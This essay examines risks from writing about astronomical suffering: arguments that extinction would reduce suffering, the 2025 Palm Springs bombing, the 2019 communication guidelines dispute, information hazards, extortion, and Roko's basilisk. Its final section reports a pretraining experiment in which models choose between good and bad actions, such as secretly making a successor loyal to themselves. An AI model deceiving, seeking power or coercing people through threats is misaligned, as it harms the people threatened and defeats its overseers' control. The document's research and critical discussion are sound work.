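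Extinction might not reduce suffering. Knutsson notes that if only humans died, more wild animals might live and suffer in their place, and nobody would be able to help them. If all sentient life on Earth died, beings that suffer could evolve again. Other civilisations might settle the parts of space that humanity would have reached and treat the beings there worse. If a powerful AI caused the extinction, it might expand beyond Earth and create far more sentient beings than it had killed. But extinction would also stop humanity from spreading suffering through space, and Knutsson doesn't claim to settle the matter. A pessimist who weighs these possibilities honestly would have to be equally unsure, and that uncertainty is a poor basis for an irreversible act.

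Many people will think these practical replies miss the point, because killing people violates their rights whether or not it would reduce suffering. Vollmer and colleagues make the same point about common-sense morality, and they call violence in the name of doing good unacceptable whatever the merits of the argument for it. The argument from rights applies even when somebody becomes convinced that a plan really would work, a case the practical replies leave open. It won't persuade a strict consequentialist who doesn't believe in rights, so the practical replies matter more for that reader.

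Even a strict consequentialist has a reason to cooperate rather than act aggressively, because people with different values can obstruct or help each other. Vollmer and colleagues expected that aggression would shut their community out of work on AI alignment and make it harder to recruit people and raise money. If the community became despised, any future work would be impossible. Since so few people work on s-risks, they would lose much of their influence if AI researchers stopped trusting them.

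Knutsson describes a more unusual argument, which relies on a decision theory in which an act's effects are not the only thing that matters. Suppose the universe is large enough to contain many agents who reason much as you do but have different values. If you decide to override everyone else for the sake of your values, that is some evidence that they will do the same, and that some of them will destroy things you care about. A single choice is only slight evidence, but it could matter if there are enough such agents and the stakes of their choices are high enough. Few readers will find this as persuasive as the thought that murder is wrong, and those who reject the decision theory have no reason to accept it.

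### The Palm Springs bombing

On 17 May 2025, Guy Edward Bartkus, 25, set off a car bomb outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California. The explosion killed him and injured four other people. At first the FBI said only that he "may have" had antinatalist leanings, according to Michigan Public's *What we know about the Palm Springs fertility clinic bombing* (2025). By early June, the Justice Department's *Washington State Man Arrested on Federal Charges Alleging He Provided Material Support* cited an affidavit that attributed the attack to his "pro-mortalism, anti-natalism, and anti-pro-life ideology". It described this as the belief that nobody should be born without consenting and that non-existence is best.

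*Killing for Nothing* (Baumgartner, 2025) distinguishes antinatalism, efilism and promortalism. Antinatalists think it is wrong to have children. Efilists (from "life" spelled backwards) extend this to all sentient beings and think it would be better for all life to cease. Promortalists add that it is better for sentient beings to die sooner rather than later. Bartkus called himself a promortalist.

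Suffering was central to how the Palm Springs bomber justified himself. In the manifesto attributed to him, quoted in The Intercept's *What is “Efilism,” the Obscure Anti-Natalist Ideology of the Palm Springs Bomber?* (2025), he argued that an earlier death prevents a person's own future suffering and, more importantly, "the suffering your existence will cause to all the other ...". This is close to the argument for extinction, but he was writing about the pain of ordinary human and animal life, not astronomical suffering in some possible future.

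His website also named his influences, which included the Reddit forum r/Efilism, the videos of a YouTuber known as Inmendham, and writings by the man who carried out the Sandy Hook school shooting. The case is evidence about a related ideology, since the accounts by the Justice Department, The Intercept and Baumgartner don't mention s-risks or any organisation that works on them. Neither does the Associated Press report *Seattle man charged with supplying explosive chemicals to bomber of Palm Springs* (Ding, Tucker and Offenhartz, 2025).

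It is unclear how much of the attack even that ideology explains. Bartkus wrote that he had borderline personality disorder, and in a recording he summed up his motive as anger that he existed. He also said that his best friend's recent suicide had affected him deeply, according to Gizmodo's *Reddit Bans Fringe Anti-Humanity Group After Attack on Palm Springs IVF Clinic*. Baumgartner groups the bombing with other "nihilistic" attacks that come out of online subcultures. But he also cites the extremism researcher Marc-André Argentino's observation that efilism isn't really nihilistic, since its followers believe they have a moral duty to end suffering. If despair came first and Bartkus then found a philosophy to fit it, different essays about suffering might have changed little, but if he was acting on a moral conviction, the arguments he had read may have helped to cause the attack.

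Prosecutors charged a second man, Daniel Park, with helping Bartkus obtain materials. The two had met in antinatalist forums, Ding and colleagues report, and Park appeared to have posted in one of them for nearly a decade. His relatives told investigators that he had made "pro-mortalist" statements since high school. He died in federal custody weeks after being charged, according to Straight Arrow News' *Fertility clinic bombing suspect dies in federal custody*, so the allegations against him were never tested at trial. The FBI's terrorism investigation was still open at the end of the year, Robles (2025) reported in *El 2025 estuvo marcado por el crimen en el Valle de Coachella*.

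The attack did nothing for the cause Bartkus claimed to serve. The clinic's embryos survived. Reddit banned r/Efilism, which had about 12,000 members, for breaking its terms of service, and a spokesperson cited its rules against content that encourages violence. A moderator of several other antinatalist forums, which Reddit left open, called the bombing unjustifiable and immoral. Inmendham, whose real name is Gary Mosher, complained that Bartkus had "put the entire subject in jeopardy", according to the Long Beach Post. Vollmer and colleagues had predicted similar harm to their own community if anyone connected with it turned violent.

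Gizmodo reports that Bartkus blamed censorship in the recording, saying that platforms were removing antinatalist content and that he could no longer find people to discuss it with. His explanation deserves little trust, but it is a reason not to assume that limiting discussion always reduces danger.

### What such cases can show

The 2025 Palm Springs attack shows that a person can believe non-existence is best because life contains so much suffering, and can commit violence in the name of that belief. The danger can no longer be called purely theoretical, but we can learn very little from one case about how often such violence happens or what causes it.

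Dividing one bomber by the forum's 12,000 members would not give a useful estimate of risk, because nobody knows how many people read the forum without joining, and it may have attracted people who were already desperate. To find out whether the ideas made a difference, researchers would need to compare people with similar grief and illness who had and had not come across efilism. Even that result might not apply to s-risks, because an essay on how to prevent conflict between AI systems gives its readers a goal other than the end of life.

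The lack of known attacks by readers of s-risk literature is only mildly reassuring. Even if 100,000 people had read about s-risks and none had become violent, the true rate could, by the usual statistical standard, still be as high as about three in 100,000. A much larger audience could then include several dangerous people. The lack of cases also can't rule out a very rare reader who does enormous harm, the possibility that troubled Vollmer and colleagues most.

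The inference could also do damage without leading to violence. Someone who privately decides that extinction would be better might stop donating to pandemic prevention, turn down a job in AI safety or argue against such work online. Vollmer and colleagues worried about people who would impede efforts to secure a good future, directly or indirectly. These quiet changes are probably more common than attacks, but they leave no police record. Researchers could look for them by asking people, before and after they read about s-risks, whether human extinction would be good and what they would be willing to do about it.

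## The 2019 communication guidelines and the charge of suppression

Vollmer and colleagues, who worked for the Effective Altruism Foundation and its research institute, wanted the 2019 guidelines to make the extinction inference less likely and to win the trust of effective altruists who try to prevent extinction. In return, Nick Beckstead, a philosopher then working for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wrote *Guidelines for Discussing Longtermism and Existential Risks* (2019), which advised people who write about x-risks to take more account of suffering-focused readers.

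Both documents circulated privately at first, and recipients had to ask before sharing them. That October, Knutsson (2019), a former researcher at the foundation's institute, publicly described the arrangement as an attempt to suppress pessimistic ideas about ethics and the future.

### The foundation's guidelines

Vollmer and colleagues wanted authors to follow their advice everywhere, from social media and meetups to books and scholarly papers. They first recommended minimising the chance that a text leads anyone to contemplate causing extinction. They asked authors to consider what a reader might conclude and how other people might garble the argument when they repeat it. They considered texts riskiest when they praise efforts to cause extinction, draw attention to the option of destroying the world, or suggest methods. If such ideas are central to a text, they advised the author to reconsider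 publishing it. If a reader might merely infer them, the author should look for ways to make that less likely. This advice links to Knutsson's paper on the world destruction argument, apparently as an example.

The 2019 guidelines recommended writing about practical ways to reduce s-risks without discussing how the future could be bad overall. For instance, an article on how to stop AI systems from carrying out threats need not address whether the future will contain more suffering than happiness. According to the guidelines, practical articles would probably do about as much good with fewer drawbacks, since plenty of theoretical ones already existed, but the guidelines gave no evidence from readers for this. Writers could also send riskier material to other researchers as private documents instead of publishing it online. The foundation had already raised awareness of s-risks in this way.

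The second recommendation was that writers who still wanted to discuss the fundamental questions do so in a balanced way. They should go beyond academic norms by including some of the best arguments against their own position and, where appropriate, mentioning that many effective altruists accept those arguments. The suggested references included several works on moral uncertainty and Beckstead's doctoral dissertation, which argues that shaping the far future is overwhelmingly important. For near-term suffering, Vollmer and colleagues suggested appealing to the common belief that suffering is bad rather than to a suffering-focused theory.

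The third recommendation was to promote cooperation and compromise, partly by acknowledging that preventing extinction and ensuring a flourishing future are also ways to improve the long term. The fourth was to use graphic descriptions of suffering only where they are essential, and to put them in context. Vollmer and colleagues feared that such descriptions could provoke rash decisions and make particular disasters seem more likely than they are, though they cited no experiments.

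A checklist applied this advice to individual texts. Before writing, authors should ask whether a new publication is worth the added risk when similar ones already exist, and should consider co-writing it with someone who disagrees. Before publishing, they should "model your least sophisticated reader" and ask whether that person might end up gloomier about the future than the author, or might come to favour raising the risk of extinction. Vollmer and Lukas Gloor, one of his co-authors, offered to comment on drafts.

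The test of the least sophisticated reader is more useful for finding passages to rewrite than for deciding whether to publish. Taken literally, it would rule out almost anything about population ethics, because somebody will misread it, and the checklist also includes weighing benefits against risks.

Vollmer and colleagues did not want anyone to lie or distort their views, and they thought honesty should take priority if an author could not reconcile it with cooperation. This rule excludes false statements but does little about omissions. Someone who expects the future to be bad overall, and writes only about bargaining between AI systems, has said nothing false. They may never notice a conflict with honesty, even though readers would have liked to know about that expectation.

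### Beckstead's guidelines

Beckstead wrote mainly for effective altruism organisations that publish on longtermism and existential risks. Open Philanthropy, 80,000 Hours, the Centre for Effective Altruism, the Center for Applied Rationality and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute endorsed his text. The researchers Nick Bostrom, William MacAskill, Toby Ord and Carl Shulman also endorsed it as individuals.

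He asked authors to acknowledge that humanity might avoid extinction and still have a very flawed future, perhaps with a great deal of suffering. This could result from bad cultural legacies, failures of AI alignment, conflict between advanced AI systems, or a single dominant power with poor principles. He did not want readers to conclude that longtermism is only about preventing extinction, or that survival guarantees a near-perfect future. He also asked authors to point out assumptions that suffering-focused readers might reject, such as that it is very valuable for many flourishing generations to exist, or that future lives will be good on average.

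The advice that mattered most to the foundation was to mention ideas for reducing astronomical harms, such as approaches to AI alignment designed to limit the damage if something goes wrong. Beckstead recommended this only if writers felt comfortable with the topic and thought that raising it might plausibly help, their audience was likely to be receptive, and they followed the foundation's guidelines. He gave advanced readers who are especially open to unusual ideas as an example of a receptive audience. He did not attach these conditions to the general admission that a surviving civilisation might go badly.

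Beckstead also put truth ahead of cooperation. He did not want authors to exaggerate how plausible an idea is, cite work that does not deserve it, or support proposals they find unpromising. He suggested that when the guidelines seemed to conflict with promoting the truth, authors could explain why they had gone out of their way to discuss a subject.

The two documents contain almost the same passage on violence, which says that anyone who advocates or commits severe violence in the name of doing good is unwelcome in the community. Beckstead gave examples: robbing a bank at gunpoint to fund a noble cause would count, while stealing an unattended laptop for the same purpose would not, because the theft is wrong but not violent. Discussing violence would not be grounds for exclusion, but both documents include a request to report serious discussion of it early.

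### What each side gave and gained

The foundation agreed to argue less in public for its more pessimistic views. Stefan Torges, its co-executive director, told Knutsson in July 2019 that it would "promote future pessimism and s-risks to a lesser extent". He thought the discussion would still improve because more widely read texts would take the foundation's perspective into account. The foundation had already commented on important articles by 80,000 Hours and on Ord's forthcoming book about existential risk.

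It also gained access to researchers. In May 2019 it hosted a workshop in the San Francisco Bay Area for 21 specialists in AI safety and strategy, some from DeepMind and OpenAI. Beckstead had invited people to a research retreat that month, apparently the same event. Vollmer and colleagues hoped for regular retreats like this, along with advice from senior researchers and better access to large donors and talented recruits.

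Writers on the x-risk side would have to qualify their claims about the value of survival, which would make their message less simple. In exchange, they could expect fewer attacks on their work and a lower risk that pessimism would lead someone to violence.

The foundation had started to turn away from public moral advocacy, meaning attempts to change people's values, before it wrote the guidelines. The two groups had worked together very little until 2018, and the foundation believed its research on s-risks had received less attention as a result. After asking other effective altruists for feedback, it decided to do less advocacy and more research, which it considered more pressing anyway, and encouraged its allies to do the same. The 2019 arrangement continued this change, so money from Open Philanthropy can't fully explain it.

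### The grant

Open Philanthropy awarded the foundation $1 million in July 2019 to support its research and operations over two years. That came to $500,000 a year, or about half of the foundation's planned 2020 budget of $994,000. Beckstead was one of two people who investigated the grant.

Open Philanthropy wrote on its public grant page, *Effective Altruism Foundation* (2019), that it shared the goal of preventing suffering but had felt ambivalent about the foundation's work to date. It thought that such speculative, suffering-focused work could be counterproductive unless it was communicated carefully. A major purpose of the grant was to encourage the foundation and similar grantees to put more emphasis on goals that people with different values share.

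The page does not mention the guidelines, but in December 2019 the foundation wrote that it expected them to increase major funders' interest in s-risks, and it gave this grant as an example. It is still unknown whether Open Philanthropy required the guidelines or whether they only reassured a funder that already wanted to support more cautious work. Funders commonly pay for work they approve of, but a private condition on which moral views a grantee may defend would be much more troubling, especially if it extended to academics the grantee did not employ.

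### Knutsson's criticism

Knutsson feared this. He was a doctoral student in philosophy at Stockholm University when Torges sent him both documents on 18 July 2019. On 26 July Torges asked whether Knutsson had considered changing the title or abstract of his paper on the world destruction argument, which a journal had already accepted, and offered to help. Knutsson refused, and Torges did not pursue it. That day Torges also asked if he could tell "Nick" that Knutsson felt unable to endorse the guidelines because he was an academic. Torges compared this to reservations at "GPI", presumably the Global Priorities Institute in Oxford. Three days later Knutsson proposed that the institute remove him from its website, and it did.

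Knutsson also describes how Torges and Vollmer each contacted another author. Torges approached a philosophy professor who had announced a seminar defending the claim that "it is not unreasonable to believe that extinction would be good overall". Knutsson did not know what Torges had said, and would not have objected to a plain warning about extremists. Vollmer spoke to someone who was about to ask on the EA Forum how utilitarians feel about thought experiments in which other beings replace humanity. According to Knutsson, Vollmer said he might have discouraged the post if it had used a "world destruction" framing. The post appeared and quoted Knutsson's paper.

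These contacts show that the foundation tried to influence how other people wrote, including people it did not employ, but not that it prevented a publication. Knutsson acknowledges that suggestions about titles are normal among colleagues, but he took this one differently because it came from an organisation that had just reached an understanding with a funder.

The claims about pressure rest on conversations that outsiders cannot check. Knutsson understood from Torges that the guidelines were binding on everyone the foundation employed or funded. He says someone told him, in essence, that he could probably get funding if he followed them. He gathered from a manager that Open Philanthropy might not have made its grant without them. He could no longer open the July version, and the foundation declined to share it. He suspected that the foundation had softened the wording after he complained.

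Knutsson also asks whether the grant was partly meant to silence pessimistic views. He suggests that Beckstead and others may have exaggerated their fear of violence to promote their own ethics. He argues that several of them had promoted utilitarian or similar views, which face the replacement objection, so they can't have been so worried that moral theories lead to killing. But Beckstead also warned x-risk writers that naive consequentialism could cause real-world harm, and he recommended articles against acting unilaterally, which weakens the suspicion considerably. None of the messages Knutsson published shows such a motive. Knutsson says he lacks conclusive evidence for some of his charges, and he attributes no malice to anyone at the foundation.

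Two weeks after publishing his essay, Knutsson asked Open Philanthropy whether the grant had depended on the guidelines and whether Beckstead had influenced their content. By his summary, the organisation replied that it had nothing to add beyond its grant page. He put similar questions to Torges. Knutsson (2019) reports that Torges first said he could not share more, and then that the foundation was not interested in engaging with Knutsson on the issue. These refusals prove nothing about the grant, but they left the most serious charge open when a simple "no", if true, would have done much to answer it.

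### The foundation's reply and the dispute over fairness

In December 2019 the foundation published the guidelines, saying that some community members had asked for transparency and that it agreed. It admitted that it should have sought feedback more systematically and that some people in its network were unhappy with the result. It had planned to give only a general update at the end of the year, but now believed it should have published the full text sooner.

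The foundation maintained its substantive position. It considered itself responsible for making sure that people who came to care about s-risks through its writing also shared its commitment to cooperation and its opposition to violence. Anyone could now check the contents of the guidelines, but not what staff had told authors in private or what Open Philanthropy had asked for.

Vollmer thought Knutsson's essay gave readers an incomplete picture because it mentioned Beckstead's guidelines only in passing. The complaint is fair, since Knutsson quoted the list of endorsers and the restrictions on sharing but did not report what Beckstead had asked x-risk writers to concede. One forum reader had seen the arrangement as a rather one-sided compromise in return for grants, but viewed it more favorably after hearing about Beckstead's guidelines.

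The same reader soon also objected that x-risk writers gave up little by mentioning astronomical suffering, since people who weigh happiness and suffering equally already regard it as terrible. Suffering-focused writers, the reader argued, had to present arguments against their own values. The two texts largely support this objection.

| Subject | Advice to s-risk writers (Vollmer and colleagues) | Advice to x-risk writers (Beckstead) |
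|---|---|---|
| How good the future will be | Avoid discussing how it could be bad overall | Admit that it could be very bad even if humanity survives |
| Moral values | Include some of the best arguments against your own view | Point out assumptions that suffering-focused readers may reject |
| Remedies | Concentrate on practical ways to reduce s-risks | Mention ways to reduce astronomical harms if the audience is receptive |

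Pointing out an assumption is less demanding than presenting the best case against it. Beckstead recommended that x-risk authors read four texts on the suffering-focused perspective, but did not ask them to pass the moral arguments on to their readers.

Vollmer replied that the two sets of recommendations were fairly similar, since both asked authors to mention moral uncertainty and the arguments that mattered to the other side while representing their own views honestly. He thought that balanced arguments would persuade more effective altruists. The foundation's recent workshops and early drafts had attracted a lot of interest from them, unlike its older writing on suffering-focused ethics. He was less sure that this would hold outside effective altruism. He added that most of the people the foundation had asked for feedback supported the guidelines, and that it would drop them if they worked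 badly.

The reader conceded that the exchange might be fair, though still uneven. How fair it looks depends on one's goals. For someone who wants to reduce s-risks, extra attention from influential organisations may be well worth defending suffering-focused ethics less vocally. Someone who thinks that spreading those ethics is itself important loses more. The reader proposed two organisations, one for s-risks and one for the ethics. The Center for Reducing Suffering now works on both.

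The reader also asked where the limits were. Vollmer said that arguing against work on extinction risks, in favour of other priorities, seemed fine. He thought that advocating voluntary human extinction might inspire riskier content, and that a lot would depend on the framing and context. These were brief answers in a comment thread, but they are more permissive than one would expect from Knutsson's account.

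### What private coordination costs

Even if nobody suppressed anything, a private agreement about what to emphasise makes it harder for outsiders to learn what a group believes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 of 100 researchers expect the future to be bad overall. Normally 40 of these pessimists say so in print, and the other 50 researchers never do. Ten of the 60 who don't say so are pessimists, so a reader who finds no such statement in someone's work can put the chance that the person is a pessimist at about 17%.

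Now suppose that private guidelines persuade 30 of the 40 outspoken pessimists to write about something else. Of the 90 people who then don't express pessimism, 40 are pessimists, so the correct figure is 44%. A reader who doesn't know about the guidelines will still estimate 17% and think the field is much more optimistic than it is. A reader who knows about them can correct the estimate, but learns less from anyone's silence than before. Publishing the guidelines therefore prevents readers from being misled, but doesn't restore the missing information.

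The guidelines also hurt researchers who are sincerely optimistic, because they give readers more reason to doubt that optimism. Most s-risk researchers may well be as hopeful about the future as Vollmer and colleagues reported, but they also asked authors, in the same document, to argue less for pessimism.

Some distrust remained more than a year later, when one participant in a forum discussion cited Knutsson's essay as evidence that influential organisations were biased against saying the future could be bad. The participant worried that this bias would lead people to underestimate the risk that efforts to help humanity survive could backfire, but was not sure that the guidelines were bad overall. Another participant had found the essay "very unconvincing and strange", but on reflection thought that it contained some evidence of bias, even though it overstated its case.

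Knutsson's criticism also reached a wider audience through Salon's *Selling "longtermism"*, a hostile 2022 commentary in which Émile Torres quoted him as saying that some people in these circles seemed willing to say whatever would achieve their goals. Torres does not mention the guidelines, but does describe the case of Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who criticised a prominent approach to existential risk in a 2021 paper. By Cremer's account, some senior scholars tried to prevent its publication and told the pair privately that criticising central figures could cost them funding from sources such as Open Philanthropy.

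That dispute involved a different argument, but it suggests that authors may hold back even without written rules when a few funders support most of a field. Advice about wording carries more weight when it comes from people close to one of those funders, even if they mean it kindly. The dispute doesn't show that the guidelines silenced anyone.

### Whether the guidelines still apply

The foundation had promised to review the arrangement at the end of 2020. Its successor in this work, the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), postponed the review until 2021. According to *CLR's Annual Report 2021* (2021), CLR then talked to staff at Open Philanthropy and extended its commitment to the guidelines until at least the end of 2022. It had not been able to give the matter as much attention as it wanted, so it planned a more thorough effort for 2022. It is unclear what came of that effort or whether the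 guidelines still apply in 2026.

The center was also considering explaining its research more widely through podcasts, forum posts and public talks once it had revisited its communication strategy. But much of that research remained unpublished because the center thought drawing more attention to s-risks could be harmful.

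## When the information itself could be misused

People who draw the extinction inference usually add premises the writer never stated. But readers who understand an article about s-risks correctly could also do harm, by using what they learn to threaten or torment others. Nick Bostrom (2011) called this kind of danger an information hazard, which he defined in *Information Hazards* as a risk from spreading true information that "may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm".

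Bostrom deliberately left false information out of his account. Much s-risk writing consists of guesses about future technology, and a wrong guess gives an attacker nothing to use, although it may still frighten people. Bostrom also did not estimate how common or serious these harms are, or weigh them against the benefits of open knowledge, so his account explains how an article could do harm but not whether a particular article does more harm than good.

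### Which hazards apply

Some of Bostrom's categories hardly apply to s-risks. A data hazard, for example, comes from specific technical information, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. The s-risk literature has no real equivalent, because nobody knows for certain how to build a program that can suffer, or even whether it is possible.

An idea hazard can arise without such detail. Bostrom's example is the idea that a fission reaction could power a bomb, which may be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs. An attention hazard can arise even from ideas that are already public. Someone who wants to do harm has to work out which of countless methods would be most effective, and defenders shorten that search when they publicly concentrate on their worst weakness. Publishing an idea that is already on the internet can therefore still add to the harm, though older publications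 reduce how much one more article can add.

A general warning gives an attacker very little. Drug cartels and dictators already threaten people with torture, and preachers threatened sinners with eternal torment long before anyone wrote about AI. But an analysis of which people would give in to which threats, and how to convince them a threat is real, could save an attacker a lot of work, and most readers can understand the problem without it.

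Emphasis matters as well as detail. Fifty articles about one scenario may add no new facts after the first, but they still mark it as the one specialists fear most. Baumann's typology partly avoids this problem by describing many scenarios briefly.

### Cruel or vengeful readers

A cruel person might read an article about s-risks and like the idea. To cause one, they would have to stay interested until the necessary technology exists, gain control of it and evade anyone who tried to stop them. For the article to have contributed, it would also have to have given them an idea they would not otherwise have thought of or taken seriously in time.

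A sadist can't cause an s-risk without power, however much he reads, and gaining that power is probably the hardest part. The readers to worry about are the few who might one day run a government or an AI company. DiGiovanni cites research linking sadism to a talent for manipulation, which suggests that some of them could be cruel.

The published case for this route relies on an analogy with Bostrom's example of weapons developers, who already have laboratories and can act on an idea soon. Nobody today could create astronomical suffering. This delay gives defenders an advantage if they act on the warnings, because they can start designing safeguards and laws now while an attacker can only wait.

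The wish to make others suffer is also very old. S-risk writers add the less obvious idea of copying sentient software, but people discuss machine sentience and copying software for many other reasons, so someone with the power to act on the idea would probably come across it anyway. Writers therefore have only a weak reason to avoid the subject, though they still have a good reason to leave out specifics.

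### Leverage for threateners

Someone who isn't cruel and only wants money or concessions may still threaten whatever the victim values most. People who write about s-risks say publicly what they most want to prevent, which could show such a person what to threaten them with.

*Factors of extortion scenarios*, an essay on how to prevent such threats, introduces the problem with an example in which Alice and Bob have $10,000 each. Alice has a button that would destroy all of Bob's money but cost her $500, and she demands $1,000 for not pressing it. The amounts favour her threat in three ways. She could gain twice as much as she might lose. Bob could save $1,000 by refusing, but if she then pressed the button, he would lose $9,000 more than if he had paid. Pressing it would cost him 20 times as much as it cost her.

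Now suppose the button destroys Bob's stamp collection instead, and Alice thinks the stamps are worth $200 to him. She can't expect him to pay $1,000 to save them. If Bob then publishes an essay saying he would rather lose $10,000 than his stamps, he restores her leverage. In the s-risk version, the threat is to harm digital minds rather than stamps. Most politicians would ignore it, but it might work on someone who cared about those minds above all else.

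Besides knowing what the victim fears, the threatener needs the means to carry out the threat, a victim who has something worth extorting and might give in, and a way to show that the threat is serious. Showing this is difficult if the harm lies in the distant future, because the threatener can't carry out a small part of it first as proof. The risk of retaliation can also deter the threatener. If Bob had his own button and was certain to use it to destroy $2,000 of Alice's money after she pressed hers, she would be risking $2,500 to gain $1,000.

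Today's s-risk researchers are poor targets for extortion. Nobody can credibly threaten to create vast numbers of suffering minds, and the few dozen people in the field control little that an extortionist would want. One defender of open discussion points out on the Effective Altruism Forum that threatening their careers or families would be easier and more frightening.

The argument is stronger for the future many advocates hope for, where powerful people and AI systems care about digital minds. *Factors of extortion scenarios* acknowledges that spreading one's values makes those values a more likely target for threats. But if many powerful agents share a value, they may be able to punish anyone who threatens it. It is unclear which effect would be larger.

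This is all theory, and it is unsettled even for idealised agents. If Alice and Bob could predict each other perfectly, Alice might give up because she foresees that Bob will refuse, or Bob might pay because he foresees that she will press the button. The fact that real kidnappers exploit what their victims love is not evidence that an essay on digital minds would give a threatener new information.

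### Roko's basilisk

A blackmailer can't coerce someone who doesn't know about the threat, so learning about it can make a person vulnerable. Bostrom uses this example to illustrate a "commitment hazard", in which knowing something weakens a person's ability to stick to a course of action. In July 2010 a user called Roko posted an argument along these lines on LessWrong, a community blog about rationality and AI. The blog's founder, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, tried to suppress the argument.

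Roko imagined a powerful and otherwise benevolent AI that would want to have existed as early as possible. To encourage people to help create it, this AI might punish those who had known about existential risks but had not given all their disposable income to the cause. It would single out people who had thought about this possibility, because they could best anticipate the punishment. The argument became known as Roko's basilisk, after a legendary reptile that kills with a glance, because hearing it supposedly put a person in danger. Roko meant it as a reason never to build such an AI, according to the Alignment Forum's *Roko's basilisk*.

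Other users broadly rejected the argument. Once the AI exists, nothing it does can change what people gave in the past, so punishing them would waste resources. This objection is decisive under causal decision theory, which judges an action only by its effects. The Alignment Forum page describes that theory as the most popular among working decision theorists.

Some rival decision theories also consider that two agents may reason in linked ways. Under these theories, an AI might sometimes have a reason to carry out a threat that somebody had foreseen. But that person would need very detailed knowledge of how the AI reasons, and Yudkowsky wrote in 2014 that nobody on Earth had it. If the person lacks that knowledge, the AI would do better to let people believe in the punishment and not carry it out. People can also refuse all blackmail as a policy, which removes the reason to threaten them.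 Nobody has formally proved which decision theories would resist every threat of this kind, but that doesn't make Roko's scenario plausible.

Yudkowsky replied to the post angrily, partly in capital letters, and called Roko an idiot. He wrote that he was banning the post to avoid giving people nightmares or giving distant superintelligences a motive to carry out blackmail. Roko said one person had already had nightmares. Yudkowsky also doubted that anyone foolish enough to think about such blackmailers knew enough to be in danger. He then deleted the post and the discussion below it, and prohibited the topic for several years.

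The ban helped make the argument famous. A few months later, an anonymous editor added the episode to an article about LessWrong on RationalWiki, an outside website, and inferred from Yudkowsky's comments that the blog's users believed Roko. Other editors there thought that Roko was promoting Yudkowsky's AI project, when he was criticising it. LessWrong users could not discuss the matter on their own site, so RationalWiki remained the main source for years.

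In 2014 the webcomic xkcd mentioned the basilisk, and Slate ran an article titled "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time". The basilisk also reached celebrity news. The Conversation's *Elon Musk, Grimes, and the philosophical thought experiment that brought them together* explained it to general readers by comparing it with Newcomb's paradox, a puzzle about a predictor that already knows what a player will choose.

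Yudkowsky later wrote on Reddit that he had "very foolishly yelled" at Roko. He said it had never occurred to him that Roko's version might be right, but he was shocked that someone who thought he had found an idea that would get people tortured had promptly published it. He also feared that somebody might find a variant that worked, and saw no benefit to readers that would justify that risk. Yudkowsky had a reputation to defend by then, but his original comment fits this account fairly well, even though its capital letters made his reasons hard for readers to guess in 2010.

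Bostrom gives another example of suppression backfiring, the rather dull memoir *Spycatcher*, which became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. Such cases can't show how often suppression fails, because successful suppression leaves little for anyone to report. The Alignment Forum page also warns against drawing strong conclusions from one unusual incident.

The basilisk does show how a moderator can draw attention to something by condemning and deleting it after people have read it. The page quotes Bostrom's advice that "in many cases, the best response is no response". An author who quietly leaves out a detail, or shares it only in a private draft, is less likely to attract attention. But quiet arrangements can attract attention too, as the foundation's guidelines did when Knutsson wrote about them.

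The ban also damaged LessWrong's reputation, since many critics now cite the basilisk as evidence that its users hold bizarre beliefs. Bostrom describes a related danger, which he calls a signalling hazard. If a subject attracts cranks, serious researchers may avoid it to protect their reputations. Someone who wants to study threats between AI systems may reasonably fear that colleagues will associate the work with the basilisk.

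### AI systems as readers

Language models are trained on large amounts of text from the public internet, so an article about s-risks may become training data. One worry is that a future AI will pick up ideas for threats from it. The defender of open discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum thinks this hardly matters, because a superintelligent system would not need human help to think of threats and would have read the whole internet anyway. This is a good reply about the general idea of threatening people, but it is weaker for less capable systems and for specific facts about who would give in to which threats.

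Another worry is that a model trained on many descriptions of badly behaved AI will behave badly itself, an effect known as self-fulfilling misalignment. To test this, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four language models from scratch in *Alignment Pretraining* and varied the text used in pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text before developers train it to act as an assistant.

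The researchers trained four models, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), on about 550 billion tokens (word fragments) each. They trained the first on ordinary web text. For the second, they filtered out discussion of AI and negative portrayals of other intelligent nonhuman characters, which removed about 9% of the main pretraining data. For the third and fourth, they added synthetic documents to the ordinary text, making up about 1% of the total. These documents showed AI systems behaving badly when the stakes were high for the third model, and behaving well for the fourth.

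The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 situations with a choice between a good and a bad action. In one of them, the assistant is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or secretly to its own. The synthetic documents covered the situations in 2,671 questions based on articles and similar sources, but not those in 1,503 questions based on textbooks. Before any training as an assistant, the models chose the bad action this often:

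| Pretraining text | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

The filtered model did better than the one trained on ordinary text, so something in what people write about AI seems to make models worse. But the filter also removed neutral and favourable discussion, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of frightening text. The extra misalignment documents are a more direct test, and they had a small effect of six percentage points on the questions they covered and none on the others. A score of 51% is weak evidence of a settled preference for bad actions, since random guessing would produce 50%. Tice and colleagues could not afford to repeat the training runs, so chance may explain part of the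 difference.

Documents about well-behaved AI had a much larger effect, which also appeared on the textbook questions and largely persisted after later training. After all four models had received the same assistant training, the researchers tested them with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless. The model pretrained on ordinary text still chose the bad action on 34% of the article questions, compared with 9% for the model trained on extra documents about aligned AI.

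The model that had read extra misalignment documents now did better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away. But in some other versions of the experiment, they added the misalignment documents only late in pretraining, and the harm persisted.

The experiment studied text about misalignment, so it does not show how text about s-risks would affect models. Its questions covered failures such as deception and power-seeking, and it did not measure whether models become more willing to threaten or torment anyone. The models were also far smaller than leading commercial ones and faced only simple two-way choices.

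The amount of added text was also large. The third model was trained on 5 billion tokens of misalignment text in the main pretraining stage. If everything ever written about s-risks came to ten million tokens, an invented figure, it would be one five-hundredth of that. But such a small share is only mildly reassuring, because it is still unclear whether a fixed number of documents could influence a much larger model.

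A direct test would be to train otherwise identical models with and without s-risk writing in their training data and see which make threats or carry them out. The Center on Long-Term Risk reported in 2025 that it was investigating how depictions of undesirable behaviour in pretraining data affect models, which comes closer to this question.

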